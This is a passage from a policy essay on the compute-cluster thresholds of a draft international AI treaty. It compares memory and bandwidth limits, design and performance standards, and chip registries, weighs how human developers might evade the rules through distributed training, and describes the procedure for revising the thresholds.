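The simulation also showed a weakness in counting only computing speed. An A100 calculates about a third as fast as an H100 but can have the same 80 GB of memory, so a site of A100s just below the threshold holds more than three times as much memory as 16 H100s. An H20 has 96 GB but counts as only 0.15 of an H100, so a site of H20s could hold eight times as much memory as the 16 H100s.

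Memory determines how large a model each site can train on its own. With too little memory, the developer can either train a model that is too small for the amount of computation, which wastes much of that computation, or divide the model among sites and send compressed intermediate results over the internet, which reduces quality.

MIRI therefore added a second size threshold. A cluster is now also covered if it has more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulation, this reduces the largest model that an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

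MIRI's estimates of the added cost differ. The April post says the change "nearly doubles the cost" of secret training and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's May paper also gives five times as many sites but puts the cost increase at roughly 50%. The 50% is for a run of 10²⁵ operations, while the fivefold increase in sites is for a model of equal quality. At Rahman's prices, the chips for a site near the threshold cost about $350,000 to $450,000 with or without the memory limit, so a developer that wanted equal quality would probably pay around five times as much.

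The burden on ordinary users is larger than Rahman suggests. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, well below the limit, but one with eight of AMD's MI300X chips has 1,536 GB. The old definition exempted the AMD server, which has the capacity of about 11 H100s, but the amendment covers it. Eight of the GPUs in a GB200 rack exceed both limits. As chips improve, the definition will cover more single servers unless somebody raises the limits.

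Rahman claims that under the change, evasion becomes more expensive and involves more people and places, so it is easier to discover. This fits the evidence better than MIRI's stronger claim that the change "closes the distributed training loophole". Governments would also have to agree on which text they were adopting. A June 2026 copy of *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still had the old definition.

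### Design standards and performance standards

Regulators in other fields face a similar choice of wording. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) distinguishes design standards, which specify exactly how firms must comply, from performance standards, which set a required outcome and let firms decide how to achieve it. A ban on direct links is close to a design standard, and a limit on achievable bandwidth is close to a performance standard. A threshold for port bandwidth falls between the two.

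Performance standards can also be loose or tight. A loose railway rule might require that plants beside the track do not become a fire hazard, while a tight one might require that they stay at least three feet away. The treaty's joint-use condition is loose, and its 25 Gbit/s condition is tight. Loose wording leaves fewer technical loopholes but gives inspectors more discretion, which firms and inspectors often dislike.

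#### The case for wiring

The main argument for a wiring rule is that an inspector can apply it, since a cable stays visible even when the operator slows the traffic. The counterargument is that finding no forbidden cable shows little, because data can take another route.

Wiring rules are also predictable, but a precise speed limit is just as predictable. An operator can check a parts list against a wiring rule before buying anything, and Coglianese and Nash report that some firms would rather follow exact instructions than pay to find their own way of meeting a target. NVIDIA likewise knew the 2022 speed threshold well enough to design the H800 around it.

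The third argument is stability, since nobody has to revise a ban on a type of link whenever training methods improve. But the ban's effect may still change. A rule about direct links would have lost most of its force when manufacturers turned to switches. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarise warned that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf" for uncertainty, because regulators may never have examined what level of performance it achieves.

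#### The case for capability

A capability rule governs something closer to the harm, because joint training depends on connection speed rather than the type of cable. It also applies equally to NVLink, Ethernet and whatever replaces them. American policy generally favours this approach. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, a 2011 executive order told agencies to use performance standards whenever feasible.

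A rule on effective communication capability is closer to the harm than a rule on wiring, but still doesn't address the harm directly. Coglianese separates rules that address the ultimate problem from rules that address one contributor to it. The treaty's ban on developing superintelligence is the first kind, and a bandwidth limit is the second. Fast communication is harmless in itself, and most fast clusters do permitted work much of the time.

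The more serious objection is about measurement. Coglianese and Nash find that performance standards work best when officials can measure the outcome directly, as a continuous monitor does in a smokestack. Otherwise, officials have to rely on a model's predictions, as they do for how a building will behave in a fire. A device can count the traffic between two pods, but the bandwidth they could achieve has to be predicted, and the prediction is only as accurate as the list of ports it is based on.

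Measurement also creates an opportunity to cheat. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives the example of Volkswagen, which evaded American emissions limits for seven years (*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, The Regulatory Review, 2017). A data centre operator could similarly cheat by slowing its network during a test.

Coglianese also warns of tunnel vision, in which regulators set a standard for one goal and overlook others. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults could not open them either and left the lids off, which increased the risk of poisoning. A bandwidth limit could have similar side effects. A limit low enough to stop training might also prevent a company from serving images, and one that ignored memory would favour the chips best suited to evasion.

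Research on regulation has not settled which approach is better. Coglianese and Nash looked for systematic studies comparing the results of the two kinds of standard and found none. Fourteen years later, Coglianese still described the superiority of performance standards as "largely theoretical".

A rule can both prescribe a design and set a level of performance. American safety rules for passenger trains require a type of construction that absorbs crash energy and specify how much it must absorb. Other rules prescribe a design but contain an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use an alternative if it proves the result is as good. A chip rule could prescribe a sealed pod with a short list of slow ports, and accept another design if the operator showed that no more data could cross its boundary than could cross the pod's.

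Coglianese and Nash suggest that a design standard may be preferable when the risk is high and an existing technology is known to work well. MIRI would say the risk could hardly be higher. But nobody has shown that a sealed pod can withstand a determined state, so sealed pods do not yet meet the second condition.

### Counting chips or computation instead

If groups of chips can train together over slow connections, a regulator might do better to ignore the connections and count the chips. One site with 16 H100s needs two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Training together at full efficiency, 32 such sites would need 23 days. Real sites would be somewhat slower, but a rule that treats them as 32 separate, harmless clusters would not account for most of what they can do together.

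*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to control AI hardware, cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that low-communication training makes the value of network restrictions "increasingly questionable".

Counting chips also works better because distributed training is inefficient. Rahman estimates that training over 100 Mbit/s connections costs about three times as much as training in one place. An evader therefore has to obtain more chips, and a good registry makes that harder. Training methods improve every year, but they don't change the number of chips in a building. Chips are also easier to count because few companies supply them. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory.

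Rahman rates several countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
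| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are judgements, and the one for bandwidth caps needs care. Rahman objects that anyone with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can afford a fast internet connection, and that slowing everybody's connection would be politically unacceptable. This is a strong argument against relying on bandwidth to stop hidden sites. It applies much less to a cap on a declared pod, where inspectors know the location and can control the ports.

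Counting chips also has weaknesses. Most chips already in use lack the features needed for remote location checks, and a developer could add older, unregistered chips to a training run. A count also doesn't distinguish between uses, since the same thousand GPUs can run an existing model for users or train a new one. A government that wants to allow only one of these uses would still have to monitor what the chips are doing or limit communication between them.

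A count also needs a rule about which chips to add together. The treaty uses location, bandwidth and joint use. A government could use ownership instead, which would cover a company's scattered sites without having to assess the network between them. But a company could hide chips by registering them under several names.

The most sceptical view is that neither chips nor connections can be governed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to Mueller the argument that AI computation is "just distributed computing", and that controlling it would require control over all distributed computing, which is at best unrealistic. This argument is hard to dispute for small models, but it is weaker for the largest because few companies make the chips and each run needs many of them. But the paper accepts that the largest runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed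 training keeps growing.

### Why one threshold is 12,500 times another

Executive Order 14110 used 100 Gbit/s, or 12.5 GB/s, to help define a cluster. The prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin used a limit of 1 MB/s between servers. Both figures concern the speed of communication between AI chips, but the first is 12,500 times the second because they serve different purposes.

A threshold that defines a cluster has to leave out unrelated machines. If the executive order had set its threshold at 1 MB/s, a typical home connection would have met it. Only the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data centre would have kept huge numbers of unrelated home computers from counting as one cluster.

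A limit meant to prevent training has to be below the bandwidth that training needs even with methods that communicate rarely. A limit of 12.5 GB/s would be almost useless, because the workers in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example could stay below it by synchronising every third step instead of every step.

Coglianese and Nash point out that setting a good threshold requires knowing the dose-response relationship, meaning how much harm follows from each level of the regulated quantity. Rahman's simulation gives a rough version of this relationship for bandwidth. It estimates the cheapest hardware that could do the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations of ordinary training, with every site below the treaty's original size threshold.

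| Bandwidth of each site | Estimated hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | $13 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | $19 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | $31 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | $119 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | $2.8 billion |

Reducing the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s slightly more than doubles the cost, while reducing it further to 10 Mbit/s multiplies the cost by about 90. That lowest speed equals 1.25 MB/s, which is close to the prototype's limit. The treaty's 25 Gbit/s is far above this whole range, which is reasonable for a definition, but a limit that high would be a poor barrier. The cost comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of lower bandwidth, because the model trained at the lowest speed would also be better. The jump in cost below 30 Mbit/s may depend on details of the simulation, which switches to a different training method there.

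The effect of a speed limit also depends on the size of the group it applies to, since 1 MB/s would hinder a rack of 72 GPUs much more than a server with two. A preventive limit should therefore state the bandwidth allowed per unit of computing capacity, such as kilobytes per second for each H100-equivalent, and whether it counts incoming data, outgoing data or both.

### Who changes the number, and who has to prove what

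Every number in these rules will need revision. A footnote in the website version of the treaty acknowledges that 16 H100s is twice the limit the accompanying book called clearly safe. Scher and colleagues say their own limit might later have to fall to eight.

Under the draft, an Executive Council oversees a technical body that proposes changes to definitions. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. For urgent security risks, the body's director can change some thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

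This procedure is fast for an emergency, but the old number returns if the two governments disagree. A government that benefited from a gap could keep it open with a veto. The thresholds that the director can change quickly include the training limits and the size of a covered cluster, but bandwidth isn't listed. Lowering the 25 Gbit/s figure might therefore require the slower procedure, even though it is the threshold that improvements in training methods affect most.

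Any procedure may be too slow if AI systems begin to invent training methods themselves. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* finds no fundamental reason why bandwidth limits would still slow research in that situation, although they might. It relies more on other measures, such as frequently wiping the chips' memory and recalculating their outputs to check them.

When nobody can be sure what a group of chips is doing, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Coglianese and Nash ask who "owns" the uncertainty, and whether a government has to wait until a danger is obvious. The draft treaty gives different answers for declared and undeclared chips. If inspectors can't get enough assurance about a declared cluster, its chips must be switched off, so the uncertainty counts against the operator. A site below the size threshold is lawful unless somebody shows that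 it is working with others or training a prohibited model.

The memory criterion requires more sites to be declared. An inspector who finds an undeclared site with 2,000 GB of memory no longer has to prove that it belongs to a secret network, because failing to declare it is already a violation. This may help inspectors more than the extra cost to evaders does.

If a rule limits achievable bandwidth, the operator has to prove compliance, because a government can't rely on speed tests to prove a violation. This requires accounting for every port, which is expensive for companies that comply. A government can justify that cost more easily for a few large clusters than for every server with a network card.
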